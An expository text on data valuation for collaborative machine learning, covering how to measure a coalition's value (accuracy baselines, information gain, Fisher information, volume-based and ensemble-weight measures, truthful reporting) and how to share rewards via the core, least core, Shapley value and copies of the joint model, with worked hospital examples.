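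Accuracy also need not be monotone. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports that, in an experiment with images of handwritten digits, adding copies of the 4s slightly lowered a model's accuracy at recognising 0s. If the parties care about recognising 0s, a party that contributes those copies has a negative marginal contribution.

### Baseline and scale

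The empty coalition must have value 0, but even an untrained model gets some cases right, so the organiser has to subtract a baseline from accuracy before using it as v. Suppose clinic A can train a model with 70% accuracy, clinic B one with 65%, and the two together one with 78%. If the baseline is 50%, as for a coin toss, the values are 20, 15 and 28. The joint value of 28 is less than the sum of the separate values, 35, so the game is subadditive.

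If 60% of patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 60% of the time without any data from the clinics, so 60% is an equally reasonable baseline. The values then become 10, 5 and 18, and the game is superadditive. Raising the baseline by 10 points lowers the pair's value by 10 but the sum of the separate values by 20. In this example, merging increases total value whenever the baseline is above 57%.

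The way the model will be used may call for a different scale. If customers will buy only a model that is more than 75% accurate, neither clinic can sell a model alone. If a saleable model is worth 1, each clinic alone has value 0 and the two together have value 1, so the game is again superadditive.

| What v counts | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | A's share of v(AB) by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
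| Accuracy above 50% | 20 | 15 | 28 | 59% |
| Accuracy above 60% | 10 | 5 | 18 | 64% |
| A model more than 75% accurate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The same thing can happen with errors. Suppose a model's root mean squared error is 10 without training, 7 with either party's data and 3 with both. The reductions are 3, 3 and 7, so the game is superadditive. The corresponding mean squared errors are 100, 49, 49 and 9, which give reductions of 51, 51 and 91, so the game is subadditive. Both scores rank the models in the same order, so someone who only wants the best model has no reason to prefer either score.

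Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, studied how such choices affect payments for individual records. One choice concerns coalitions with too little data to train the intended model. For example, ordinary least squares regression has no unique solution when there are fewer records than variables. The organiser must choose a coalition size below which to switch to another method or treat the model as untrained. On a credit dataset, moving this threshold could change the median record's payment by about five times the average payment. The problem is smaller when every party has thousands of records, because any non-empty coalition can then train the model.

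Diehl and Wilson also point out that a biased organiser could compute the payments under several defensible measures and choose the one that favours a particular party. They show that once the values under each candidate measure are computed, finding the best one for that party takes little extra work. They suggest safeguards such as agreeing on the measure by consensus and recording how the organiser arrived at it. For a few hospitals, the simplest safeguard is probably to write the baseline, the scale and the treatment of small coalitions into the contract before anyone computes a value.

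### Money earned

Money has a natural unit, and parties can transfer it to one another. Diehl and Wilson see promise in revenue models because these models come close to the original meaning of v, the reward a coalition could obtain by itself. That reward is hard to estimate for a model that nobody has sold or used.

One simplified approach values correct detections and subtracts the cost of false alarms. For a diagnostic model, Diehl and Wilson write the net benefit as

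T − [p / (1 − p)] × F

where T is the rate of correct detections, F is the rate of false alarms, and p expresses how costly a false alarm is. At p = 0.5, a false alarm costs as much as a correct detection gains. At p = 0.6, it costs one and a half times as much. Suppose one model has T = 0.30 and F = 0.10, and a more cautious one has T = 0.24 and F = 0.05. At p = 0.5 the first is worth 0.20 and the second 0.19, but at p = 0.6 the values are 0.15 and 0.165. The experiments of Diehl and Wilson varied p over exactly this range, and the payments for most records changed significantly.

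Hospitals may also have no clear income from a better model. Sim and colleagues give this as one reason their scheme avoids money, and add that a hospital mainly wants better predictions for its future patients. Measuring value in money would require hospitals to put a price on a correct diagnosis. It is more practical for firms that already sell predictions or can observe what their errors cost.

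### Information gain

Sim and colleagues avoid choosing test cases by measuring how much the data reveal about the model's parameters, written θ. In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes what is known about θ before seeing the data, and a posterior distribution describes what is known afterwards. Entropy, written H, measures the uncertainty in a distribution. The information gain is the prior entropy minus the posterior entropy:

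v(C) = H(θ) − H(θ | D_C)

where D_C is the pooled data of coalition C. With no data the two entropies are equal, so v of the empty coalition is 0 without any choice of baseline.

The simplest case is estimating one unknown average. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with variance 1, and each record equals θ plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. The inverse of the variance is called the precision. The prior has precision 1 and each record adds 1, so after n records the precision is 1 + n and the variance is 1/(1 + n). A normal distribution with variance s² has entropy ½ log(2πe s²). The gain is therefore

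½ log(2πe) − ½ log(2πe / (1 + n)) = ½ log(1 + n)

using natural logarithms. Two parties with three records each have a value of ½ log 4 = 0.693 alone and ½ log 7 = 0.973 together. The second party to join adds only 0.280, although its records are as good as the first party's. The pair would need 15 records, not six, to be worth twice as much as one party alone.

Information gain has diminishing returns of this kind whenever the parties' datasets are independent given θ. To see why, write party i's marginal contribution to C as the remaining uncertainty that its data remove:

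H(θ | D_C) − H(θ | D_C, D_i)

The information that D_i gives about θ always equals the information that θ gives about D_i. The contribution can therefore also be written as

H(D_i | D_C) − H(D_i | D_C, θ)

Conditional independence means that once θ is known, the other parties' data don't help predict party i's, so the second term is H(D_i | θ) for every coalition. The first term cannot rise as C grows, because a larger coalition's data predict party i's at least as well on average. The difference therefore cannot rise either, which makes the game submodular.

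Independence can fail when the parties' data share a source of error. Suppose a hospital has one measurement of θ, with the usual noise of variance 1 and an additional scanner error of variance 1. Its information gain is ½ log 1.5 = 0.203. A laboratory knows the scanner's error exactly but has no data about θ, so its own value is 0. Together they can remove the scanner error, which raises their value to ½ log 2 = 0.347. Both datasets depend on the scanner error, so they are not independent given θ, and the laboratory adds 0.144 to the hospital's value despite having a value of 0 alone.

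Parties that measure value by information gain must agree on the model and the prior instead of on test cases. In the earlier example, raising the prior variance from 1 to 100 would make each party worth 2.854 alone and the two together worth 3.199. The pair would then be worth only 12% more than one party, compared with 40% under the original prior. With a very small prior variance, the pair would be worth almost twice as much as one party. A party with distinctive data and a party with ordinary data may therefore prefer different priors.

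A more basic problem is that data can reduce uncertainty without being correct. For linear regression with normal noise, Sim and colleagues' formula uses the inputs and the noise variance but not the recorded outcomes. A hospital that entered blood pressure readings at random would receive the same value as a careful one with the same inputs, unless the organiser knew its readings were noisier.

Sim and colleagues checked whether more information led to better predictions. They divided data on diabetes patients and on Californian house prices among three parties, and compared the model each party received from the collaboration with the one it could train alone. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the true outcomes. In about 15% of the comparisons, the model from the collaboration scored worse. They say this may be partly chance, but they also found causes, such as an unsuitable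 model. In one set of comparisons on the diabetes data, scores improved in 631 of 750 cases with a suitable model, but in only 388 of 750 with an unsuitable one. More data make a model more confident, and this score penalises confident errors heavily. Information gain is also a poor guide when each party can already train a good model alone, but such parties have little reason to collaborate.

### Fisher information

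Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. Its inverse is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. In the example with unit noise, each record contributes 1, so each party has a value of 3 alone and the two have a value of 6 together. Information gain in that example is half the logarithm of 1 plus the Fisher information. The two measures rank coalitions identically but produce different games, because only Fisher information is additive, meaning that a coalition's value is the sum of its members' separate values.

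Chen compared the two on artificial data divided among seven providers, using mutual information, which is another name for information gain. The Shapley values were as follows:

| Provider | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher information | 0 | 162 | 500 | 501 | 1007 | 3003 | 3868 |
| Mutual information | 0.002 | 1.404 | 1.613 | 1.617 | 1.884 | 2.314 | 2.327 |

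Provider 1 has a single record that is almost useless for estimating the parameter, and providers 3 and 4 have nearly identical data. Fisher information and mutual information rank the providers in the same order, but provider 7 receives about 24 times as much as provider 2 under Fisher information and only 1.7 times as much under mutual information.

Chen then asked whether the organiser could give the providers models in proportion to their Shapley values without giving any group a reason to leave. The organiser could do this under Fisher information but not under mutual information, where providers 2 to 5 would have received too little. Chen explains that both conditions can hold only if data is about equally useful to every coalition. Under mutual information, a provider adds much less to a large coalition than to a small one. Chen also warns against choosing a measure because it gives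 a convenient outcome.

The warning matters because Fisher information produces this outcome by not deducting for overlap. If hospital B submitted an exact copy of hospital A's records, both hospitals would receive full credit. An additive game also cannot help the parties decide how to group themselves, because every coalition structure has the same total value.

When a model has several parameters, its Fisher information is a matrix, which the organiser also has to reduce to one number. Chen added the matrix's diagonal entries in a test with breast cancer data. Three simulated hospitals had about 200 records each, at different distances from the model's boundary between malignant and benign. Chen expected records near the boundary to be the most valuable, but the hospital that had only such records received 317, while the others received 1369 and 2801. A likely reason is that each record's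 contribution also grows with the square of its inputs, which tend to be larger far from the boundary. For the same reason, changing a feature's unit from metres to centimetres would multiply its diagonal entry by 10,000 and could change the hospitals' ranking.

### Spread and similarity

Other measures need neither test cases nor a probabilistic model. *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts the records in a matrix X, with one row per record and one column per feature, and defines its volume as the square root of the determinant of XᵀX. The volume is large when the records vary in many directions and small when they are few or similar. The parties have to agree on which features to include and how to prepare them, but they need not agree on a prediction task.

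This generality is also a weakness, because the volume does not depend on the labels. Xu and colleagues prove that the dataset with the larger volume gives the smaller squared error in linear regression when the data has one feature, but there are counterexamples with more features. In 500 random trials per setting, with up to ten features, they compared two datasets of equal size and found that the one with the larger volume gave the smaller error more than half of the time, which is weak evidence for paying one hospital more than another.

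Copying records also inflates the volume. With ten features, submitting every record twice multiplies it by 2⁵ = 32. To limit this, Xu and colleagues divide the space of possible records into small cubes and replace the records in each cube with a summary such as their average. They allow a limited bonus for the number of records in a cube, which they can set so that copying raises the value by no more than about 10%. Larger cubes protect better against copying but also hide real differences between patients.

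The 32-fold increase would also occur if two parties brought different records with the same spread in every direction. Under the original volume, they would be worth 32 together and 1 each alone, which is strongly superadditive. Yet Sim and colleagues' information gain for linear regression, which is half the logarithm of a very similar determinant, is subadditive for the same data. Much of this difference comes from the logarithm.

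A dishonest party can also make its data more diverse by adding random noise, as *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation* (2022) notes of data sellers. The paper proposes measuring both the diversity of the seller's data and their relevance to the buyer's. This suits a setting with one buyer, but hospitals that pool data as equals would have to agree on whose patients define relevance.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) lists several more measures that do not require training a model, some of which compare a party's data with a reference dataset. *LAVA* (2023) uses a distance between the training data and a validation set that takes account of the labels. Repeating the whole training set up to five times left this distance unchanged, because the proportions of different records stayed the same. The measure protects less well against a party copying only its own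 records, because this shifts the mix towards them and can raise the pool's value if they resemble the validation set. It also gives ten records the same value as ten thousand in the same proportions.

### Weights in a joint prediction

Parties that do not want to share data can share predictions instead. *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted host that sends public cases to each party's private model. The host combines the models' predictions into a weighted average, called an ensemble prediction, with weights that can change from case to case. In the paper's weighted-ensemble game, v(C) is the total weight of C's members, averaged over all the cases.

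Suppose half the public cases are older patients and half are younger patients. Three models have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the older patients, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the younger ones. Their average weights are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The game is additive, so these averages are also the Shapley values, and the host does not need to evaluate any other coalitions. The parties have to agree on the public cases and how to set the weights.

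Hu and colleagues support the measure with an upper bound on the ensemble's error. The bound depends on each model's error multiplied by its average weight. But it holds for good and bad weights alike, so it does not show that a model with a larger weight contributes more. Whether it does depends on how well the host sets the weights. The values also describe each party's influence when everyone takes part. A hospital with an average weight of 0.3 may have an excellent model of its own, so its weight does not measure what it would lose by leaving.

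### Truthful reporting

A party may be able to raise its value under any of these measures by altering the data it supplies. In the example with normal noise, a party that submits each of its three records twice appears to have six, and its information gain rises from 0.693 to 0.973. If the parties know the validation set, they can also manipulate accuracy by discarding records that do not resemble it. Sim, Fan and colleagues conclude that honest reporting requires the value to depend on something the parties do not know.

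They use a hidden validation set T and define

v(C) = log p(T | D_C) − log p(T)

which is how much the coalition's data raise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the validation set. On average, this equals the information that the coalition's data contain about the validation set. It is therefore monotone on average, but on a particular validation set a coalition can have a negative value.

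The logarithm gives parties a reason to submit their true data. Suppose a hospital's true data imply that a hidden patient has a 70% chance of heart disease. If the hospital submits those data, it expects a score of 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.61. If it copies records until the model predicts 90%, it expects 0.7 log 0.9 + 0.3 log 0.1 = −0.76, because the penalty is much larger if the patient doesn't have the disease. Scoring by accuracy would not discourage the copying, since both models predict disease and would be right equally often.

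Sim, Fan and colleagues prove that honest reporting also maximises a party's expected Shapley value, if the other parties are honest. The proof requires the parties to agree on the model and its prior, and the validation set to come from that model. In experiments with three parties, they compared honest reporting with five alternatives: withholding half the data, adding noise to the outcomes, adding noise to the inputs, submitting three copies and inventing mislabelled records. Honest reporting gave the highest value on every dataset when the validation set was clean. When they added enough noise to the validation outcomes, withholding data or submitting noisy data sometimes scored higher, because the resulting model was less confident.

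A hidden validation set makes the earlier dispute harder to settle. The hospitals still need to agree on which patients it should represent, but they cannot inspect it to check that the organiser kept to the agreement. They could agree on the proportion of each type of patient and let an outside auditor check that the set matches.

If no validation set is available, Sim, Fan and colleagues hold out some of each party's data and test every coalition on each held-out set. A party's reward is the sum of its Shapley values on the other parties' held-out sets. Its own set is excluded because the party could otherwise gain by submitting data that predict one another well. Different parties therefore face different tests, so two parties that contribute equally may receive different rewards. One party's false records can also reduce the others' rewards, as happened in the experiments when a party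 invented mislabelled data. In the three-hospital example, C would be tested only on patients from A and B. Its data on a different population could then receive little credit, even if the hospitals wanted a model that works for all their patients.

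## Sharing a divisible payoff and testing whether all parties stay

After agreeing on a measure of value, the parties have to divide what the joint model brings in. The simplest reward to analyse is money, which is divisible, so a euro that goes to A cannot also go to B or C. Suppose each unit in the three-hospital table is a million euros a year in licence fees, and any coalition can license its own model for the amount in the table, whatever the other hospitals do. The grand coalition then has 8.5 million euros a year to share.

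### The core

A division of v(N) gives each party i a payment xᵢ. Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive. The core is the set of divisions with

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

If x(S) were smaller than v(S), the members of S could leave, earn v(S) and share it so that each gained. Chen applied this test to Fisher information and mutual information.

The core is empty for the three hospitals. B can earn 4 alone, and A and C can earn 7.5 together, so a division in the core would have to total at least 11.5, but only 8.5 is available.

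The core can be empty even when no other coalition structure has a higher total than the grand coalition. In Maschler's three-player example, a single player is worth 0, any pair 8 and all three 9. A division in the core must give each of the three pairs at least 8. Adding these three conditions counts every player twice and gives 2 × 9 ≥ 24, which is false, so the core is empty.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found the general condition in the 1960s. Give each coalition S a weight λ_S of at least 0, so that for every party the weights of the coalitions containing it add up to 1. The weight can be read as the fraction of the year for which a coalition operates, with every party busy all year. The core is non-empty exactly when

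Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N)

for every such choice of weights. A coalition structure corresponds to a weight of 1 on each of its coalitions. In Maschler's example, a weight of ½ on each pair gives 12, which exceeds 9.

A non-empty core implies the condition. If x is in the core, Σ λ_S v(S) is at most Σ λ_S x(S), which equals v(N) because the weights on each party's payment add up to 1. The converse follows from the duality theorem of linear programming: the smallest total payment that satisfies every coalition equals the largest weighted sum of values. For the hospitals, both are 11.5, reached with payments of 4, 4 and 3.5. A funder who wanted all three in one project would have to add 3 million a year to the 8.5 million they earn together.

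Maschler's game is superadditive, so superadditivity does not guarantee a non-empty core. A monotone game does have a non-empty core if one party is necessary, meaning that coalitions without it earn nothing. Paying everything to that party satisfies every coalition, because coalitions that include it cannot earn more than v(N). Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) note in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* that when every value is 0 or 1, the core is non-empty only if such a party exists. They study how to pay the creators of web pages that a chatbot uses in an answer. If either of two pages would have been enough, each creator can claim the full reward, so no division satisfies both and the core is empty.

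The hospital that supplied the labels for the pharmacy and the insurer is also a necessary party. The Shapley payments of 5.67 to the hospital and 0.67 each to the pharmacy and the insurer are in the core. Putting the hospital first in every joining order gives payments of 4, 1.5 and 1.5, which are outside the core because the hospital and the pharmacy would together receive 5.5 but could earn 6 without the insurer.

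### Convex games

In a convex game, the Shapley value is always in the core. It is the average, over all joining orders, of the divisions that pay each party its marginal contribution when it joins. In any one order, each member of a coalition S joins after the same members of S as it would if only S were joining in that sequence, and perhaps after some outsiders as well. Convexity means that the outsiders cannot lower its contribution. Without outsiders, the members' contributions add up to v(S), so S receives at least v(S). This holds for any coalition, so every order gives a division in the core. Averaging preserves these inequalities, so the Shapley value is in the core too.

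Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for the Shapley value to be in the core. In the game with the pharmacy and the insurer, each of them adds 2 when joining the hospital alone but only 1 when the other has already joined. The game is therefore not convex, but its Shapley value is still in the core.

Few games in machine learning are convex. Yan and Procaccia (2021) point out in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* that supervised learning typically has diminishing returns, so marginal contributions fall as coalitions grow instead of rising as convexity requires. They also write that the Shapley value of a convex game is the most equal division in the core, but this does not always hold. If A alone is worth 1, B alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 2, the game is convex and the Shapley value gives A 1.5 and B 0.5, but the core also contains the equal division of 1 each.

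### The least core

When the core is empty, the parties can look for the division that comes closest to satisfying everyone. The complaint of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the amount its members would gain by leaving. The least core is the set of divisions that make the largest complaint as small as possible. It is the solution of a linear program: choose the payments and a number e to

minimise e, subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − e for every coalition S other than N.

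For the hospitals, the conditions are

x_A + x_B + x_C = 8.5
x_A ≥ 4 − e, x_B ≥ 4 − e, x_C ≥ 3 − e
x_A + x_B ≥ 5 − e, x_A + x_C ≥ 7.5 − e, x_B + x_C ≥ 7.5 − e

Adding the conditions for B and for {A,C} gives 8.5 ≥ 11.5 − 2e, so e is at least 1.5. If e is 1.5, both conditions hold with equality, so B receives 2.5 and A and C together receive 6. The same argument for A and {B,C} gives A 2.5, which leaves 3.5 for C. These payments also meet the other conditions, so they are the only division in the least core.

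| Coalition | Value | Least-core payment | Complaint | Shapley payment | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| {B} | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| {C} | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.33 | −0.33 |
| {A,B} | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.17 | −0.17 |
| {A,C} | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 5.92 | 1.58 |
| {B,C} | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 5.92 | 1.58 |

Under the Shapley value, the two pairs that include C have the largest complaints, so the least core moves a little money from A and B to C. A and B would still do better alone.

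*Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2023) relaxes the core in the same way and interprets e as a cost of leaving. Suppose the hospitals sign a contract that charges any departing coalition 1.5 million. After the charge, B would get 2.5 million by leaving, and A and C would get 6 million together, the same amounts they receive by staying. With a smaller charge, some coalition would gain by leaving no matter how the 8.5 million was divided.

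Such a contract would keep the three hospitals together even though they could earn 3 million more in total by splitting up. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends the least core for collaborations that every party has to join, such as networks that emergency services share with commercial operators. The hospitals have no comparable reason to stay together.

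The least core is also useful when the core is not empty, because e can then be negative. In the game with the pharmacy and the insurer, the smallest e is −0.5, with payments of 6, 0.5 and 0.5. Every coalition then receives at least 0.5 more than it could earn alone.

### Letting the parties split

If the hospitals may form several groups, each group shares what it earns among its members. The strict test of stability requires x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, including coalitions whose members now work in different groups. Lee and colleagues call the set of outcomes that pass this test the coalition structure core.

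Only a structure with the largest total value can pass. If another structure had a higher total, at least one of its coalitions would be worth more than its members now receive. This leaves two structures, {{A,C}, {B}} and {{B,C}, {A}}, each with a total value of 11.5.

In the first structure, B works alone and receives 4. B and C could earn 7.5 together, so C must receive at least 3.5. A and C have 7.5 to share, so A can receive at most 4, and it would not accept less because it can earn 4 alone. The only stable payments are therefore 4 to A, 4 to B and 3.5 to C. A and B have no reason to pair up, since they could earn only 5 together, and all three would earn less as a single group. The second structure, which swaps A and B, has the same stable payments.

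A and C earn 0.5 more together than apart, and C takes all of it, although the gain also requires A's data. A and B are equally good partners for C, and they compete for C because neither has another good partner. As long as A keeps more than 4, B can offer C slightly better terms and still gain, so A has to concede until it keeps only 4. B's availability therefore determines how A and C split the payoff, even though B never joins C.

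These payments depend heavily on who else is in the market. With only A and C, any split of the 0.5 is stable. Adding B gives it all to C. If the third hospital were instead a copy of C, and C and its copy gained nothing from each other's data, A would get the whole 0.5. The core is often criticized for this sensitivity, since one new hospital can shift the entire gain from one side to the other even if that hospital ends up working alone.

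Lee and colleagues use a weaker test in their own calculations, which lets only part of an existing group break away. A and C can then share their 7.5 in any way that gives A at least 4 and C at least 3. At least one outcome always passes, because no group can split when every party works alone. However, that outcome passes even though A and C would gain by merging. The weaker test suits cases where parties can leave a project but cannot easily start one with somebody from another group.

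Under the strict test, there may be no stable outcome. In Maschler's example, if two players share 8, one of them has at most 4. The player left out has nothing, and can offer that player 5 and keep 3. The player now left out can break up the new pair in the same way. The grand coalition is not stable either, because its core is empty.

### Fairness axioms or stability

Much of the work on paying for data uses the Shapley value. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (2025), which considers owners who combine datasets for a buyer, gives the usual reason, which is that no other measure satisfies the Shapley value's four axioms. Yan and Procaccia challenged this consensus and proposed the egalitarian least core, the division in the least core with the smallest sum of squared payments. It satisfies all of these axioms except additivity.

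Yan and Procaccia see little need for additivity, which others defend because it makes the values computed for each test case add up to the value for the whole test set. An organiser can instead define v on the whole test set from the start. They argue that stability matters more if the values are used as payments, because a coalition that receives less than its market value has a reason to leave.

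But giving up additivity has another drawback. By Young's theorem, any efficient and symmetric rule other than the Shapley value must sometimes change a party's payment even though its marginal contributions stay the same. Suppose B improves its data so that it can earn 5 alone and 6 with A, while every other value in the hospital game is unchanged. A still adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value remains 2.58. The smallest possible e rises to 2, and the least core now contains many divisions. In all of them B receives 3, and A and C share 5.5, with between 2 and 3 going to A. The egalitarian rule gives A 2.75, which is 0.25 more than before, because B's data improved.

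The nucleolus is another way to choose from the least core. After minimising the largest complaint, it minimises the second largest, and so on. Here it gives A 2.5, B 3 and C 3, so C's payment depends on a tie-breaking rule that the hospitals may never have discussed. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, found that the choice of rule can also change which players appear harmful. A contract based on the least core should therefore specify the rule.

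Yan and Procaccia also cite a behavioural study by Williams (1988) as evidence that the core predicts how people divide money in markets better than the Shapley value does. In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024), Gemp, Mao and colleagues add a 2020 study by d'Eon and Larson, in which people's divisions violated both additivity and the null-player condition. The null-player violation counts against the egalitarian least core as much as against the Shapley value, since both give a null player nothing.

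Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core*, doubt that stability matters much in machine learning. They observe that the values of single records are mostly close to zero and that randomness in training can change their ranking, which makes these values a poor basis for payment. This objection is weaker when each player is a whole hospital.

However, stable payments depend on individual coalition values, which may be wrong. Harris and colleagues describe a game in which errors in a tiny fraction of these values completely change the result. Suppose an answer draws on twenty web pages and is correct only if it uses all of the first ten, so the core is non-empty. If the organiser's estimates also give full value to any coalition containing all of the second ten, they are wrong for about 0.1% of coalitions. Yet the lowest level to which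 any division can reduce the largest complaint rises from 0 to ½, because the two halves now appear to have equal claims to the whole reward.

Harris and colleagues also prove that if the grand coalition's value is known and no coalition's estimated value is off by more than δ, a division from the estimated least core has a true largest complaint within 2δ of the lowest possible. For the hospitals, errors of up to 0.2 million would put the largest complaint at most 0.4 million above that minimum.

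The Shapley value's averaging can hide information that the least core reveals. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) studies features that help an image classifier when little of an image is visible but harm it when all the rest is visible, and gives a six-player version. Four useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and earn a bonus of 60 if all four are present without either of two distractors. Each distractor adds 5 to any coalition but removes the bonus. The Shapley value gives each distractor 3, while the egalitarian least core and the nucleolus give each −10.

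The negative score is clearly more informative for explaining a classifier. Used as a payment, it would charge each distractor 10 to join, although a distractor could earn 5 alone. The grand coalition earns only 50, while the useful four could earn 100 without the distractors. If the players were firms, it would make sense to leave the two distractors out, but neither payment rule can do this while it keeps all six together.

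### Experiments with removing data

The main experimental test for comparing valuation methods is to rank training records by value, remove the highest-ranked ones in steps, and retrain the model after each step. A faster fall in performance means the ranking placed more of the important records near the top. Yan and Procaccia ran this test on 200 simulated records and 600 photographs of dogs and fish. Ranking by the least core did clearly better than ranking by estimated Shapley values on the simulated data and slightly better on the photographs.

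The test limited each method to between 5,000 and 50,000 evaluations of v. One standard method for estimating the Shapley value needed about 2.17 million evaluations to converge on the simulated data. The test therefore compared results that an analyst can compute with relatively few evaluations, and the exact Shapley value might have done better.

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado repeated the experiments. The least core was again better at finding the most valuable records, but its advantage on the photographs was only about half a percentage point of accuracy, which they considered inconclusive. On the simulated data, measuring the loss from removing each record did about as well as either method, so they questioned whether those data were a good test. For finding mislabelled emails, an estimate of the Shapley value detected about 50% more of them than the least core did.

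Gemp and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024, allowing each method 50,000 evaluations. On Boston house prices and a diabetes dataset, removing the records that the least core ranked highest damaged the model more than removing those the Shapley value ranked highest. The Shapley value did better on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human judgements about which of two chatbots answered better. The players were 1,000 of these judgements, and v measured how well chatbot ratings fitted to them predicted 10,000 other judgements. Gemp and colleagues left open what makes one method better for a particular dataset.

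Kera and colleagues tested a method that approximates the nucleolus on the original two datasets. They removed up to 35% of the records, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the accuracy over these removals. Average accuracy was lower than when records were removed by Shapley value, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points on the simulated data and 0.3 to 0.6 points on the photographs, so their ranking was better on both datasets. They still consider the practical advantages of the least core poorly understood.

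These results are useful for choosing training data but give little guidance on how to pay hospitals. The experiments test whether a ranking identifies influential records, whereas a data owner's decision to stay depends on the size of its payment and what it could earn elsewhere.

### A least-core mechanism for federated learning

Ni and colleagues apply the least core to organisations. In their simulation, a cloud provider, an online retailer, a university and a bank train a model to detect network intrusions. Each has records of different kinds of attack. Profit is proportional to the model's F1 score, weighted across the types of attack.

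Paying by the amount of data would give the cloud provider 48% of the profit, although many of its records are redundant. Paying each party according to how much the full group would lose if it left would give the bank more than the university, whereas the least core gives the university more. Ni and colleagues explain that the university has a strong potential partner in the cloud provider. The university scores 0.46 alone and the cloud provider 0.49, but together they reach 0.70. The bank scores only 0.28 alone and adds little to small groups.

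They describe the university and the cloud provider as a credible breakaway group. But if profit is proportional to the score, the two would earn more by leaving separately than together, since their solo scores of 0.46 and 0.49 add up to 0.95. Adding the bank's solo score brings the total to about 1.22, and no F1 score can exceed 1. The core is therefore empty, and the parties would earn more in total by separating completely than by staying in the grand coalition, whatever the retailer scores.

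To test a larger group, Ni and colleagues divided each organisation into four, making sixteen parties. Evaluating every coalition would have required 65,534 models besides the one for the full group. They stopped enlarging a coalition when a new party added little or when the coalition's value was already close to that of the full group, which reduced the number of models to 97.

A second simulation, on predicting heart disease, shows that a least-core division can be far from an acceptable offer. Three medical units hold different information about the same patients, and profit is proportional to recall, the share of actual cases that the model detects. The joint model has a recall of 0.857.

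| Party | Value alone | Least-core payment | Shapley payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics unit | 0.500 | 0.143 | 0.179 |
| General clinic | 0.607 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Cardiology department | 0.821 | 0.464 | 0.429 |

Ni and colleagues prefer the least core here because it gives more to the cardiology department, whose data are the most relevant. But the least core leaves every unit with 0.357 less than it could earn alone. The department would give up 43% of its profit to help raise recall from 0.821 to 0.857. It would be much more willing to join if its reward were a copy of the joint model.

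## Rewarding parties with copies of the model

In the heart-disease simulation, dividing the profit left every medical unit with less than it could earn alone. If the reward were the model itself, each unit could have a copy with a recall of 0.857, higher than any reaches alone, and none would lose by joining. But the organiser would have to decide whether a party that contributed little should receive the same model as one that contributed a lot.

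### A separate cap for each party

Chen illustrates the difference with two parties whose data are worth 1 each alone and 2 together. If the reward is money, the only division that satisfies both is 1 each, which is no more than they had before, whereas both can receive 2 if the reward is a model.

If a coalition S rewards its members with money, the payments can't add up to more than v(S). If each party i in S instead receives a copy of the model with value rᵢ, the condition is rᵢ ≤ v(S) for each party, so the total can be several times v(S).

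This reverses the ranking of coalition structures for the three hospitals. If every member of a coalition receives its full model, the totals are:

| Coalition structure | Total value of the copies |
|---|---|
| {A,B,C} | 3 × 8.5 = 25.5 |
| {A,C}, {B} | 2 × 7.5 + 4 = 19 |
| {B,C}, {A} | 2 × 7.5 + 4 = 19 |
| {A,B}, {C} | 2 × 5 + 3 = 13 |
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 |

When each model counted only once, the grand coalition's total was 3 below the best available. When each hospital's copy counts, it is 6.5 above the next best. In every monotone game, even one that is not superadditive, no coalition structure has a higher total than the grand coalition, because no smaller coalition can train a model worth more than v(N). This assumes that one party's use of the model doesn't reduce its value to the others.

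### Stability with copies

The core's test of stability compares v(S) with the total that the members of S receive, but this comparison does not work when the rewards are copies of a model. In another of Chen's examples, any single party is worth 1, any pair 2 and all three 3. Suppose each party receives a model worth 1.5. Every pair then receives a total of 3, more than its value of 2, so by this test no pair has a reason to leave. But two parties could leave, train a model worth 2 and each keep a copy, which is worth more than the 1.5 each receives by staying.

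Chen and Sim and colleagues therefore use a different condition, under which rewards are stable if every coalition S contains at least one member i with rᵢ ≥ v(S). That member can't gain by leaving with the others, and the others can't form S without it. For S = N, the condition requires at least one party to receive the full model.

Checking every coalition separately would take 2ⁿ − 1 comparisons, but Chen proves that n are enough if v is monotone. Number the parties so that r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ. The rewards are stable exactly when

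rₖ ≥ v({1, …, k}) for every k from 1 to n.

Suppose these n inequalities hold. Take any coalition S and let k be its highest-numbered member. S is a subset of {1, …, k}, so v(S) ≤ v({1, …, k}) ≤ rₖ, and party k has no reason to leave with S. Conversely, if the rewards are stable, some member of {1, …, k} receives at least v({1, …, k}). Party k receives at least as much as that member, so rₖ ≥ v({1, …, k}). Checking stability for 30 hospitals therefore takes 30 comparisons instead of more than a billion.

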